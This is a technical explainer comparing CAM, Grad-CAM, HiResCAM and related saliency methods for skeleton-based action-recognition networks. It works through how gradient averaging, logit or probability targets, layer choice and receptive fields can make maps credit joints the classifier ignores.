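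Disagreement between the two maps on such a model is more informative, because it points to a mistake. One possible cause is storing the feature maps before the layer's final ReLU instead of after it. The gradient is then zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative. In the drinking clip, the hand-near-face filter has an output of zero in frames 2 and 3. If the ReLU's inputs there were negative, the filter's five gradients would be 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and its weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.48. Dropout, which disables random units during training, may also still be active between the pooling and the linear layer, which gives some filters a weight of zero.

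CAM needs a rebuilt version of VGG-16, so Grad-CAM's better result in the occlusion test by Selvaraju and colleagues may reflect a difference between networks as well as between methods. Their localisation comparison has the same problem, and neither method did consistently better in it. With one guess, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on the original network and 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt one. With five guesses, it was 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 45.1% for CAM.

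### Heads that break the match

With other heads, CAM's formula no longer accounts for the logit, and Grad-CAM's weights can vary from clip to clip or hide differences between cells.

| Head | Gradient within one feature map | Changes from clip to clip? |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, one linear layer | Same in every cell | No |
| Average pooling, several dense layers | Same in every cell | Yes |
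| Flattened features, one dense layer | Varies between cells | No |
| Flattened features, several dense layers | Varies between cells | Yes |
| Recurrent layer over time | Varies between time positions | Yes |
| Attention pooling | Varies between cells | Yes |

If several dense layers follow the pooling, the averaging in step 3 still loses no information, but the weights depend on which hidden units are active. Suppose the rising-wrist filter reaches the logit only through a hidden unit that computes ReLU(mean − 0.3). In the drinking clip the mean is 0.24, so the unit's output and gradient are both zero, and Grad-CAM gives the filter no weight. In a clip with a slightly faster lift and a mean of 0.31, the filter would get its full weight.

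Flattening means passing every cell to the dense layer separately, without pooling. With ST-GCN's 256 filters and 1,875 cells, each class would then have 480,000 weights instead of 256. The same filter can count for a class at the wrist and against it at the knee, but Grad-CAM replaces the filter's 1,875 weights with their mean. Draelos and Carin show that their HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell, gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score when there is a single dense layer. With several dense layers, neither method guarantees this. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) derives the Grad-CAM weight for that case as a sum over every path of active units from the feature map to the logit, in which each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

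A recurrent layer, such as an LSTM, processes the time positions in order, carrying a summary forward. If the head uses only the final summary, the gradient for an early frame passes through many more steps than the gradient for a late one, and often shrinks as a result. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over time, so it gives both frames the same weight.

Attention pooling replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean, whose weights a(t,v) add up to 1. If we hold those weights fixed, the gradient in each cell is w_k^c · a(t,v), and its average over the cells is w_k^c/N, whatever the weights are. Grad-CAM would then produce the same map as it would for a plain mean, even if nearly all the attention were on the joints of one hand. In a real model the attention weights also depend on the feature maps, which adds a second term to the gradient, so the map's values can be higher or lower than CAM's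 formula gives.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) states that Grad-CAM can credit a cell that has no effect on the output when gradients vary between cells. This condition applies to the flattened, recurrent and attention heads in the table.

### Logit or probability

The backward pass can start from any differentiable output, and the choice changes the map. Selvaraju and colleagues used the logit for classes but the log-probability for image captions. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, report finding Grad-CAM code that uses probabilities. If a model's last layer is a softmax, code that starts from the model's output will use probabilities without warning.

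With a pooled linear head, the gradient of class A's probability with respect to a cell is

∂p_A/∂F_k(t,v) = (p_A/N) · (w_k^A − Σ_j p_j w_k^j)

The sum is the average of all the classes' weights, including A's, in proportion to their probabilities. The map before the cut is therefore

(p_A/N) · (M^A(t,v) − Σ_j p_j M^j(t,v))

It is contrastive, like a difference map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the corresponding relation between Grad-CAM maps for any layer.

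With two classes, the map simplifies to p_A(1 − p_A)/N times the difference map. For the drinking clip, with probabilities of 79% and 21%, p_A(1 − p_A) is 0.168. If the gap between the logits were 10 instead of 1.3, this factor would be 0.000045, and the same difference map would be about 3,700 times fainter.

Rescaling the colours can undo this fading, but only while the arithmetic is accurate. With a gap of about 17 or more, p_A rounds to exactly 1 and, as in very long training runs, only the gradient through B's logit remains nonzero. The rescaled map is then the map for B with its signs reversed, so it no longer compares the two classes. In Cai's example, an image network assigned the class "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit-based map highlighted the animal, but the probability-based map did not.

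Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, which avoid the ambiguity of single logits, but they suggest logits for Grad-CAM because the gradients of probabilities tend to vanish when the model is confident. They also tried the log-probability, but for Grad-CAM they could barely see a difference from the probability. Taking the logarithm only removes the factor p_A from the formula, and this factor is the same for every cell, so the rescaled maps must be identical apart from rounding.

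As a compromise, Cai adds the logit and the log-probability and takes the gradient of the sum, which keeps the map from fading. When the model is certain, however, the gradient of the log-probability vanishes. This leaves the ordinary logit map, which still depends on the weights that all classes share.

The log-odds of class A avoid both problems. They equal

log(p_A/(1 − p_A)) = s^A − log Σ_j≠A e^(s^j)

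and their gradient in a cell is

(1/N) · (w_k^A − Σ_j≠A q_j w_k^j), where q_j = p_j/(1 − p_A)

The q_j are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The map is the probability map divided by p_A(1 − p_A), so it has the same pattern but does not fade as p_A approaches 0 or 1. It is also the weighted contrast that the original "Why Not Other Classes" paper proposed. The code should compute the log-odds from the logits, as on the right of the first formula, because they can't be recovered from a probability that has rounded to 1.

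*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* tests how much the contrast matters. The researchers trained a VGG-16 network on 200 bird species and chose images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive Grad-CAM scores for one species. Before blurring, the top species had, on average, 71.2% of the top two species' combined probability. Keeping its regions raised that share to 74.7% with the logit map and 85.8% with the probability map. Keeping the runner-up's regions raised the runner-up's share from 28.8% to 46.1% with the logit map and 75.9% with the probability map. The measure favours the contrastive probability map because it compares the same leading classes that the map is designed to separate. But it is suitable for testing explanations of why the model chose one action over another.

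*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses models with planted triggers, also found that CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities. Those results are for images, but the algebra applies equally to skeletons. The log-odds are the better target for explaining one action against its rivals, while the logit is suitable for explaining the logit itself.

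### Negated gradients and evidence against a class

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a map of the regions that count against a class. They reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging, then continue as before:

α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_t,v (−g_k^c(t,v))

Negating the gradients reverses the sign of the whole Grad-CAM map, because every step before the ReLU is linear in them. The ReLU then removes the scores that were originally positive and keeps those that were originally negative, now with their signs flipped. The ordinary map sets these negative scores to zero. A program that saves the map before the ReLU can produce both versions from one run.

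For the drinking clip, the negated logit map is blank because every score in the original map is positive. The map for the log-odds of drinking against throwing has negative scores at frames 2 and 3, so those frames appear in its negated version, with frame 3 brighter.

Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations and write that removing the highlighted content would make the model more confident in the class. With a pooled linear head, setting the highlighted cells to zero does raise the class logit. Changing the person's movement may not raise it, because changing a wrist's coordinates alters many cells at once, and some of them may have positive scores.

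### Other ways of choosing the weights

Several variants keep step 4 but replace the average gradient with another weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define the main ones in a common notation. The last column of the table shows the weights their definitions give for a head with average pooling and one linear layer, ignoring constants that affect all filters equally. F̄_k is the mean of feature map k.

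| Method | How it chooses the weight of filter k | Weight with a pooled linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Plain average of the gradient over all cells | w_k |
| XGrad-CAM | Average of the gradient, with each cell counted in proportion to its activation | w_k |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients only, each multiplied by a factor built from second and third derivatives | w_k/(2 + w_k F̄_k) if w_k is positive, otherwise 0 |
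| Ablation-CAM | Share of the logit lost when filter k's whole map becomes zero | w_k F̄_k |
| Score-CAM | Class score after using the feature map as a mask on the input, passed through a softmax across filters | Always positive, with no fixed relation to w_k |

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduced XGrad-CAM to satisfy two conditions, sensitivity and conservation, as closely as possible. Sensitivity means a feature map's total score should match the change in the logit when that map is removed, and conservation means all the scores should add up to the logit. On a standard ST-GCN, XGrad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, so their agreement there is also not independent evidence.

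Grad-CAM++ differs from CAM on such a network, mainly because it drops filters with negative weights. In the two-joint example, this turns the knee's negative score in frame 2 positive. The rest of its formula often has little effect. If each of 256 filters adds only a little to the logit, the denominator 2 + w_k F̄_k is always close to 2, and Grad-CAM++'s weights are nearly proportional to the head's positive weights. This fits the conclusion of Lerma and Lucas, *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022). *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that Grad-CAM++ maps can also change abruptly when an intermediate quantity crosses zero.

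*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses no gradients, in response to criticism of gradient-based methods. In the drinking clip, deleting the rising-wrist map lowers the logit by 1.2, and deleting the hand-near-face map lowers it by 2. Dividing these drops by the original logit of 3.2 gives weights of 0.375 and 0.625. The rising-wrist filter gets the smaller weight because it is less active in this clip, although CAM gives it the larger one. A drawback of dividing by the logit is that a negative logit, which can occur for a class the model rejects, reverses every sign in the map.

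Score-CAM also needs no gradients, but it runs the whole model once per filter. Cai reports that it took more than 32 hours on 50,000 images with ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's masks are also harder to justify for skeletons than for images. Multiplying a pixel by zero makes it black, but multiplying a wrist's coordinates by zero moves the wrist to the origin, and multiplying them by 0.5 moves it halfway there. The model then scores a distorted body instead of one with a hidden wrist.

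Differences between the gradient-based variants can be small. In Cai's tests on ResNet-50, which has a pooled linear head, the model's confidence fell by 13.8% when only the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM remained visible, and by 14.3% for Grad-CAM++. With random filter weights, it fell by 67.4%.

Localisation accuracy is a poor way to choose between these formulas. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value, which removes the distinction between filters that support a class and filters that count against it. The boxes around objects still improved slightly, with localisation error falling from 59.7% to 58.2%.

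## How averaging the gradient can credit joints the classifier ignores

Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight, averaged across joints. If the classifier's head uses the same filter differently at the wrist and at the knee, that weight may be wrong for both joints, and the map can then credit a joint that has no effect on the class score.

Suppose a network's last layer has one feature map, with a value of 1 at the wrist and 5 at the knee in each of two frames. The head weights each cell separately instead of pooling them. For a given class, the weight is 2 on each wrist cell and 0 on each knee cell, and there is no bias. The logit is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, all from the wrist.

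| | Wrist, each frame | Knee, each frame | Sum over both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Gradient (the head's weight) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The average gradient is (2 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1, so the Grad-CAM map equals the feature map, and the knee is its brightest joint. Setting the knee's cells to zero would leave the logit at 4. Doubling them to 10 would also leave the logit at 4, but it would double the knee's Grad-CAM score.

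Averaging can also hide joints the classifier uses. If the head's weights were 1 at the wrist and −1 at the knee, the average would be 0 and the Grad-CAM map would be blank, even though the wrist would be adding 2 to the logit and the knee subtracting 10.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin trace the problem to what a single weight can do to a feature map. A positive weight keeps the sign of every cell, a negative weight reverses them all, and neither changes the relative sizes of the cells. No single weight can brighten a filter at the wrist while dimming it at the knee. HiResCAM avoids this by using each cell's own gradient:

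H^c(t,v) = Σ_k g_k^c(t,v) · F_k(t,v)

In any cell, the Grad-CAM score minus the HiResCAM score is therefore

Σ_k (α_k^c − g_k^c(t,v)) · F_k(t,v)

A filter contributes most to this difference where it is very active and its gradient is far from the average, such as at the knee in the example.

The guarantee for HiResCAM concerns a head with one dense layer, which may have a separate weight for every cell:

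s^c = b^c + Σ_k Σ_t,v w_k^c(t,v) · F_k(t,v)

The gradient in each cell is then w_k^c(t,v), so the HiResCAM score is Σ_k w_k^c(t,v) · F_k(t,v). The head adds these scores and the bias to get the logit, so a positive score means that the cell raised the logit. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where multiplying each coefficient by its variable shows how much that variable contributed to one prediction.

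The proof applies only to the last convolutional layer, and only if a single dense layer follows it. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with a pooled linear head or HiResCAM on a network with one dense layer.

With a second dense layer, HiResCAM can miss a joint that matters to the prediction. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x), where x is the wrist's activation, and the logit is 3 minus twice the unit's output. If x is 1.5, the unit's output is 0 and the logit is 3. A small change to x has no effect, so the gradient and the HiResCAM score are both 0. But setting x to 0 would lower the logit to 1.

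With any differentiable head, if the logit does not depend on a cell, that cell's gradient is zero, and so is its HiResCAM score. Grad-CAM can still give the cell a nonzero score because its average includes gradients from other cells.

### How the maps differ on photographs

To compare the methods in trained networks, Draelos and Carin used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines around 20 kinds of object. They trained variants of two standard image networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, with one dense layer and no global average pooling, since pooling would have made the maps identical. They measured the distance between each map and the contributions that the head added up.

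For Grad-CAM on the ResNet variant, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM it was necessarily 0 for every class, because the reference was the HiResCAM formula itself. The experiment shows that averaging alters the maps of trained networks, but it didn't measure how often the change would mislead a reader, and the distances have no natural scale to judge them by.

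Draelos and Carin also asked 42 online workers to compare unlabelled pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For 16 of the 20 classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, and for 18 they more often judged it to be more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM maps also matched the object outlines slightly better. Their mean overlap score on the ResNet variant was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

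The maps that looked better to people were less faithful. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM tends to highlight a larger area than the network used, which helps when the aim is to outline an object. They argue that an explanation should never be judged by how well it overlaps with the object.

The HiResCAM paper includes medical examples that show how this could matter in practice. For two lung findings from a network trained to detect abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the network was relying on the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how common the error is.

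### Networks that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by building networks that cannot use part of an image and checking whether the maps highlight it anyway. They began with a theorem about a small, untrained network, which has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, then max pooling, then one linear layer. They make four assumptions:

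- The linear layer's weights on the lower half of the feature maps are all zero, so the logit ignores that half.
- The remaining weights and the filter values are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- All these draws have the same variance.
- There are more than 20 filters.

Under these assumptions, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position, after negative scores are set to zero, is at least a positive constant times the overall size of the pixel values in the image patch at that position. This also holds for the ignored half, so Grad-CAM is expected to highlight any part of it that isn't completely black.

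The proof shows where the positive score comes from. Each filter's Grad-CAM weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. For given feature maps, the same is true of the score in each active cell. Setting negative scores to zero removes half of the possible outcomes and leaves a positive average. The calculation is the same in both halves of the image, so an ignored cell has the same expected score as an equally active cell that the network uses. In this random network, then, Grad-CAM does not distinguish between the two halves at all. (The condition of more than 20 filters comes from an approximation in the proof, and the expected score is positive with fewer.)

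Training could weaken a network's activations in the part of the image it ignores, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a realistic network. They modified VGG16, which has three dense layers, by fixing the first dense layer's weights on the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of cells at zero. Cells higher up still receive some information from the image below them, so the region that could not affect the output was the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area. The modified network had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the fixed weights.

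The two test sets, STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN, contain 100 images each. Every image shows two animals of the same kind, one in the visible area and one in the hidden strip. STACK-MIX joins the upper part of one photograph to the bottom strip of another, which leaves an obvious seam. STACK-GEN avoids the seam by using an image generator to draw one animal on top of another.

Their measure divides the norm of the scores in the hidden strip (the square root of their summed squares) by the norm of the whole map, then multiplies by 100. The result is not the percentage of the total score that falls in the strip. A uniform map would score about 49, which is 100 times the square root of 0.24, the fraction of the map that the strip covers. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its summed squared scores in the strip.

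| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM did better than a uniform map but still highlighted animals that could not affect the network's output. Its results varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 13.4 and 11.6. EigenCAM, which finds the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, did slightly worse than a uniform map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients, yet they had nearly the same problem as Grad-CAM. All three have this problem because they give each feature map one weight for all its cells, however they choose that weight.

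HiResCAM's score of 0 follows from the mask, because zero weights produce zero gradients. However, its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was hidden from the network. The other 37% could affect the prediction through cells higher up. In this network, a HiResCAM score of zero means that the head ignored the cell, but the network may still have used the part of the image beneath it.

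Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found the same failure with a different design. They arranged four photographs in a grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classification head, so the class score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. When they put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner, Grad-CAM highlighted both, but Layer-CAM, which weights each cell by its own gradient, did not.

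In that experiment, each head pooled only its own quarter of the feature maps. The gradient was zero in the other three quarters, but Grad-CAM averaged it over all four. Pooling therefore protects against the failure only if it covers every cell in the map. A pose model that pools each body part separately could have the same problem.

### Which pose models are at risk

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at the last layer before pooling is the same in every cell, so the failure does not arise there. *Improving Skeleton-based Action Recognition with Robust Spatial and Temporal Features* (2020) describes this head as part of the common design for skeleton models. Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, tested CAM and Grad-CAM on one such model, EfficientGCN, using clips of writing and jumping, and the two methods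 ranked the joints identically. Kundu and colleagues take this result as a sign that Grad-CAM depends strongly on the chosen layer, but the algebra of the head is enough to explain it.

Adding dense layers after full pooling doesn't cause the failure either, but some pose and time-series models have heads whose gradients differ between cells.

*MotionBERT* (2022), a network that learns general features of human movement, is one example. For action recognition, its head averages features over people and frames but not over joints, then applies dense layers with one hidden layer. The gradient is therefore the same in every frame but can differ between joints. Averaging it over frames changes nothing, but averaging it over joints can credit the knee for a feature that the classifier uses only at the wrist.

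One remedy for this kind of head is to average the gradient over time only. *FG-SSA* (2023), a method for selecting useful sensor signals, computes Grad-CAM this way, with a separate weight for each combination of filter and signal. If each joint counts as a signal, the averages in the wrist-and-knee example are 2 for the wrist and 0 for the knee. The scores are then also 2 and 0, the same as for HiResCAM.

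Allemand, Mazzella and colleagues may have encountered this failure in *Deep self-supervised learning with visualisation for automatic gesture recognition* (2024). They laid out 79 joints over 100 frames as an image and trained a convolutional network with a dense head to tell one-handed signs from two-handed ones. The network classified all 34 test clips correctly. For most one-handed signs, Grad-CAM highlighted the moving hand. For two-handed signs, every map was the same and highlighted the legs and torso, which were still.

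Averaging could explain this if some filters were strongly active at the legs but the classifier head used them only at the hands. Alternatively, the network may have relied on the still joints. Allemand and colleagues tested neither explanation. Computing HiResCAM on the same network would help distinguish them, but it wouldn't be conclusive because the network has several dense layers.

In a clearer case, *PG-MCTFormer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to recognise imagined movements from brain recordings. The network's last feature maps have 17 time positions, but its head uses only the final one, so the gradient at the other 16 is zero. The paper averaged the gradient over all 17, and the resulting saliency maps generally grew brighter from the middle of the recording onwards. The paper concluded that the network relied more on sustained activity than on the first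 response to the cue.

That conclusion may be right, because earlier layers carry information forward to the final position. But the map shows only when the filters that matter at the final position were active, and their earlier activity may not have affected the output. HiResCAM would not resolve this either, since it would highlight only the final position.

Using an earlier layer can create the same problem in a standard skeleton model, because the layers in between can make the gradient vary from cell to cell. In *Choose Your Explanation*, Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024) compared Grad-CAM maps from before and after an attention layer in two graph networks. The rank correlation between the maps was 0.24 on NTU RGB+D 60 and −0.13 on the infant videos. Averaging may have contributed to these low correlations, but the two layers also have different feature maps, and Tempel and colleagues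 did not compute HiResCAM.

Anyone with access to a model can check whether averaging changes its maps by measuring how much the gradient varies within each feature map. Averaging has no effect if the gradient is constant within each one, and if it varies, they can use the same gradients to compute the HiResCAM map for comparison without running the network again.

### How to build a masked-joint test

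Draelos and Carin and Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran their experiments on images, as did Rao and colleagues. There appears to be no published repetition on skeleton or time-series models. The algebra shows that the failure can happen in a pose model, but not how large it is after training. A test could adapt the masked-image design to an ST-GCN trained on Kinect skeletons:

1. Choose six of the 25 joints to hide, namely both knees, ankles and feet. In every graph layer, remove the links between these joints and the rest of the body, including any links that the network learns. Compute the visible joints' input features without using the hidden joints.
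2. Change the head so that it averages over the 19 visible joints only, then train the network from scratch.
3. Check the mask by replacing the hidden joints' coordinates with those from another clip. No logit should change.
4. Make test clips that combine the visible joints from one clip of jumping with the hidden joints from another. Make a second set with the same visible joints but with legs from someone standing still.
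5. Compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the last layer, and measure how much of each map falls on the hidden joints.

Removing the links between joints stops graph convolutions from carrying information about the knee's movement to the hip, where the classification head could use it. Rao and colleagues achieved the same separation by processing each photograph on its own.

With 75 time positions, the head uses 75 × 19 = 1,425 cells and ignores the other 450. For a filter with weight w_k, the gradient is w_k/1,425 in the cells the head uses and 0 in the rest. Its average over all 1,875 cells is w_k/1,875, and Grad-CAM applies this weight to the knees as well as the shoulders. A graph convolution uses the same filters at every joint, so a filter that detects upward movement at the shoulders may also respond at the knees. If it does, and its weight is positive, it will add to the knees' Grad-CAM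 scores.

The two sets of test clips would show whether this happens. Their visible joints are identical, so their logits must be identical. If the knees in the Grad-CAM map are bright when the legs jump and dim when they are still, the map reflects movement the classifier cannot use. HiResCAM should score the hidden joints zero in both sets, so that result would only check the code.

The ratio of norms would let us compare these results with the image results. Six joints out of 25 are also 24% of the map, so a uniform map would again score about 49. A more practical measure is how often a hidden joint has the highest score, since readers tend to notice the brightest joint first. Measuring the maps before negative scores are set to zero would also be useful, because the theorem's positive average depends on setting them to zero.

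The masked network should still be reasonably accurate. Hiding the legs reduced accuracy only slightly even for Song and colleagues' ST-GCN, which had trained on complete skeletons, and a network trained without the legs could adapt to their absence.

A head that ignores six joints completely is an extreme case. To measure the effect of averaging in a more ordinary model, a researcher could train a second network that has a single dense layer and learns a separate weight for every filter and joint. HiResCAM would give each cell's exact contribution to the logit, and its difference from Grad-CAM would measure the error that averaging introduces.

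## Choosing the layer and mapping scores back to the body

CAM and Grad-CAM score the cells of a feature map. To colour a skeleton, software transfers each score to the joint and frame in the cell's label. This step can mislead even when the scores are exact, because in the last layer of a standard skeleton network, the cell labelled "left wrist" can depend on every joint over almost five seconds.

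### What one cell covers

In Yan and colleagues' ST-GCN, each of the nine layers has temporal filters nine positions long, and the fourth and seventh layers halve the number of time positions.

A filter nine positions long adds eight positions to the receptive field. The first four layers receive positions one frame apart, so each adds 8 frames. Layers five to seven receive positions two frames apart and add 16 frames each. The last two receive positions four frames apart and add 32 each. Together with the starting frame, this gives

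1 + 4 × 8 + 3 × 16 + 2 × 32 = 145 frames

or 4.8 seconds at 30 frames a second.

Each layer also extends the receptive field by one link along the skeleton. In a Kinect skeleton, the left wrist is nine links from the left foot, by way of the elbow, shoulder, upper spine, middle spine, pelvis, hip, knee and ankle. No joint is farther from the wrist, so after nine layers the wrist's cell covers all 25 joints. In the 18-joint OpenPose skeleton, no two joints are more than eight links apart, so every cell in the last layer covers the whole body.

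| Layer | Time positions in a 300-frame clip | Frames one cell covers | Links one cell reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 300 | 25 | 3 |
| 4 | 150 | 33 | 4 |
| 6 | 150 | 65 | 6 |
| 7 | 75 | 81 | 7 |
| 9 | 75 | 145 | 9 |

Some newer networks combine information from different joints in earlier layers. *Comprehensive Assessment and Early Prediction of Gross Motor Performance in Toddlers* (Chun, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses CTR-GCN, a graph network that computes additional links between pairs of joints from the clip itself. It pools over time to compute these links, so a single layer can bring information from any joint and any frame into a cell.

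A receptive field is the outer limit of what can influence a cell, and the middle of it usually has the most influence. If all nine temporal weights in every ST-GCN layer were equal, about 95% of the influence on a cell would come from the central 71 frames, or 2.4 seconds. If each graph convolution simply averaged a joint with its neighbours, the left-wrist cell would get about 16% of its value from the left wrist, 41% from the three joints of the left hand, 24% from the left elbow and shoulder, and 19% from the rest of the body. It would then be fair to label the cell "left arm" but not "left wrist". Trained weights can concentrate the influence or spread it further. ST-GCN also has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so increase the influence of the cell's own joint.

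### When the brightest joint is the wrong one

A score can end up at the wrong joint. Suppose, for example, that a graph network has two layers with one filter each. Each filter gives a joint the value of its neighbour farther from the centre of the body, and a residual connection adds the joint's own value. The only nonzero input is at the left hand.

| | Hand | Wrist | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
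| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With a pooled linear head and a positive weight, the CAM map peaks at the wrist. The hand gets a quarter of the total score, even though the class score depends only on the hand. The map still accounts exactly for the logit.

Training such a classifier does not discourage this drift, because the head averages each feature map and so counts evidence equally in any cell. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts this with training on a label for every pixel, which rewards keeping information in place. It also describes a worst case for CAM on images, in which the map gives no credit to the pixel responsible for the prediction.

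Researchers have observed the mismatch in trained image networks. *FAME* (2026) traced feature-map cells back to the input in face-recognition networks and found that, in the deeper networks, cells at the top of the map drew on the centre of the face instead of the matching area of the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, and found that the highlighted region often depended on parts of the image outside it.

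With a skeleton model, you can directly check how far one joint's influence spreads by changing the coordinates of one wrist, running the network again, and recording how much each cell in the last layer changes. If the elbow's cells change as much as the wrist's, the map cannot distinguish the two joints.

### Which layer to use

An earlier layer gives more precise locations. At the third layer of ST-GCN, a cell covers 25 frames and joints up to three links away, so a high score at the left wrist cannot be due to a leg. But the early filters may detect movements that many actions share, and six more layers determine how those movements affect the class. The scores from the third layer generally do not add up to the logit, and averaging the gradient can distort them. CAM can't be used there because the head's weights apply only to the last feature maps.

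The last layer is therefore better for explaining how the classifier head reached its score, while an earlier layer can help narrow down where in the body the evidence arose. Because maps from different layers measure different things, they can disagree substantially, even within one model. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, argues that CAM maps are not interchangeable and that studies should report where the evidence comes from. For a pose model, this means naming the layer and giving its receptive field in frames and links. If a cell covers 145 frames, for example, a bright spot at 4.1 seconds may reflect evidence from anywhere in that window.

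### Inputs that already combine several joints

Engineers often centre a skeleton by subtracting the pelvis position from every joint in every frame. Suppose a person crouches, lowering the pelvis from 0.9 to 0.6 metres, while holding one wrist still at 1.2 metres. After centring, the wrist's height rises from 0.3 to 0.6 metres and the pelvis stays at zero. The network's input now shows a rising wrist, and a map may highlight it even though the wrist never moved. Subtracting the first frame's pelvis position from every frame avoids this, because the pelvis's later movement stays in the data.

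Some models take the body's overall position as a separate input. *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition* (Nishida and Ishiguro, 2026) describes emotion classifiers that receive 24 joints and a virtual 25th node for the position of the whole body. A high score at that node relates to where the person is, so colouring it as a joint would be wrong.

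Bone inputs replace a joint's position with its position relative to the next joint towards the trunk. The wrist's node then holds wrist minus elbow, so moving the elbow alone changes the data at both nodes. Velocity inputs subtract each frame's positions from the next frame's, so a tracking error in one frame affects two entries. These inputs can help a classifier, but they widen the receptive field before the first layer, by one link for bones and by one frame for velocities. CAM and Grad-CAM can't separate the contributions of the combined joints or frames, because they compute scores at the feature maps, not at the original coordinates.

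### Stretching the map over time

To draw a score for every frame of a 300-frame clip, software stretches ST-GCN's 75 time positions, either by repeating each score four times or by interpolating between scores. Suppose a joint has scores of 2, 6 and 4 at positions centred on frames 120, 124 and 128. Linear interpolation gives 3, 4 and 5 for frames 121 to 123 and 5.5, 5 and 4.5 for frames 125 to 127. The scores now rise and fall gradually around a peak at frame 124, but only three of the nine values come from the network, and the position at the peak takes input from frames 52 to 196.

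The way software aligns the stretched map adds a small error. ST-GCN's positions are centred on frames 0, 4, 8 and so on (counting from zero), while a common interpolation setting centres them on frames 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5. At 30 frames a second, the shift is 0.05 seconds, which is negligible next to a receptive field of 4.8 seconds. It would matter more for a network with short filters.

The ends of a clip need more care because, at the first 18 and last 18 of the 75 positions, the receptive field extends past the clip into padding. Almost half the map is therefore partly based on padding, and a change in brightness near either end may be unrelated to the person.

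Yan and colleagues extended short Kinetics clips to 300 frames by replaying them from the start, so a 100-frame clip appears three times. A cell in the middle of the map covers the whole clip at least once. The same raised arm can get a different score in each copy because the surrounding frames differ. Averaging the three scores gives one value for each original frame. Without this step, a reader might think the person repeated the action.

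Chun and colleagues interpolated their Grad-CAM maps to the network's 80 input frames. Those frames were randomly selected from a longer video, so equal distances along the map may not represent equal times. A reader needs the original frame numbers to find when something happened.

### Why CAM on a time series marks moments but not coordinates

A graph network at least keeps a cell for each joint. A network that convolves only over time does not, because each filter in its first layer adds up all the input channels, such as the height of one wrist:

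h(t) = ReLU( Σ over channels d and offsets u of w_d(u) · x_d(t + u) )

After the sum over d, CAM can score time t but cannot divide that score among the channels. A graph network has the same limitation within each joint because its first layer combines the joint's three coordinates. For example, a CAM map cannot show whether the wrist's height or depth mattered.

*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) applies CAM to sensor recordings of two badminton strokes, a smash and a clear. CAM highlighted the same stretch of time in every channel, so it didn't show which aspect of the movement distinguished the strokes.

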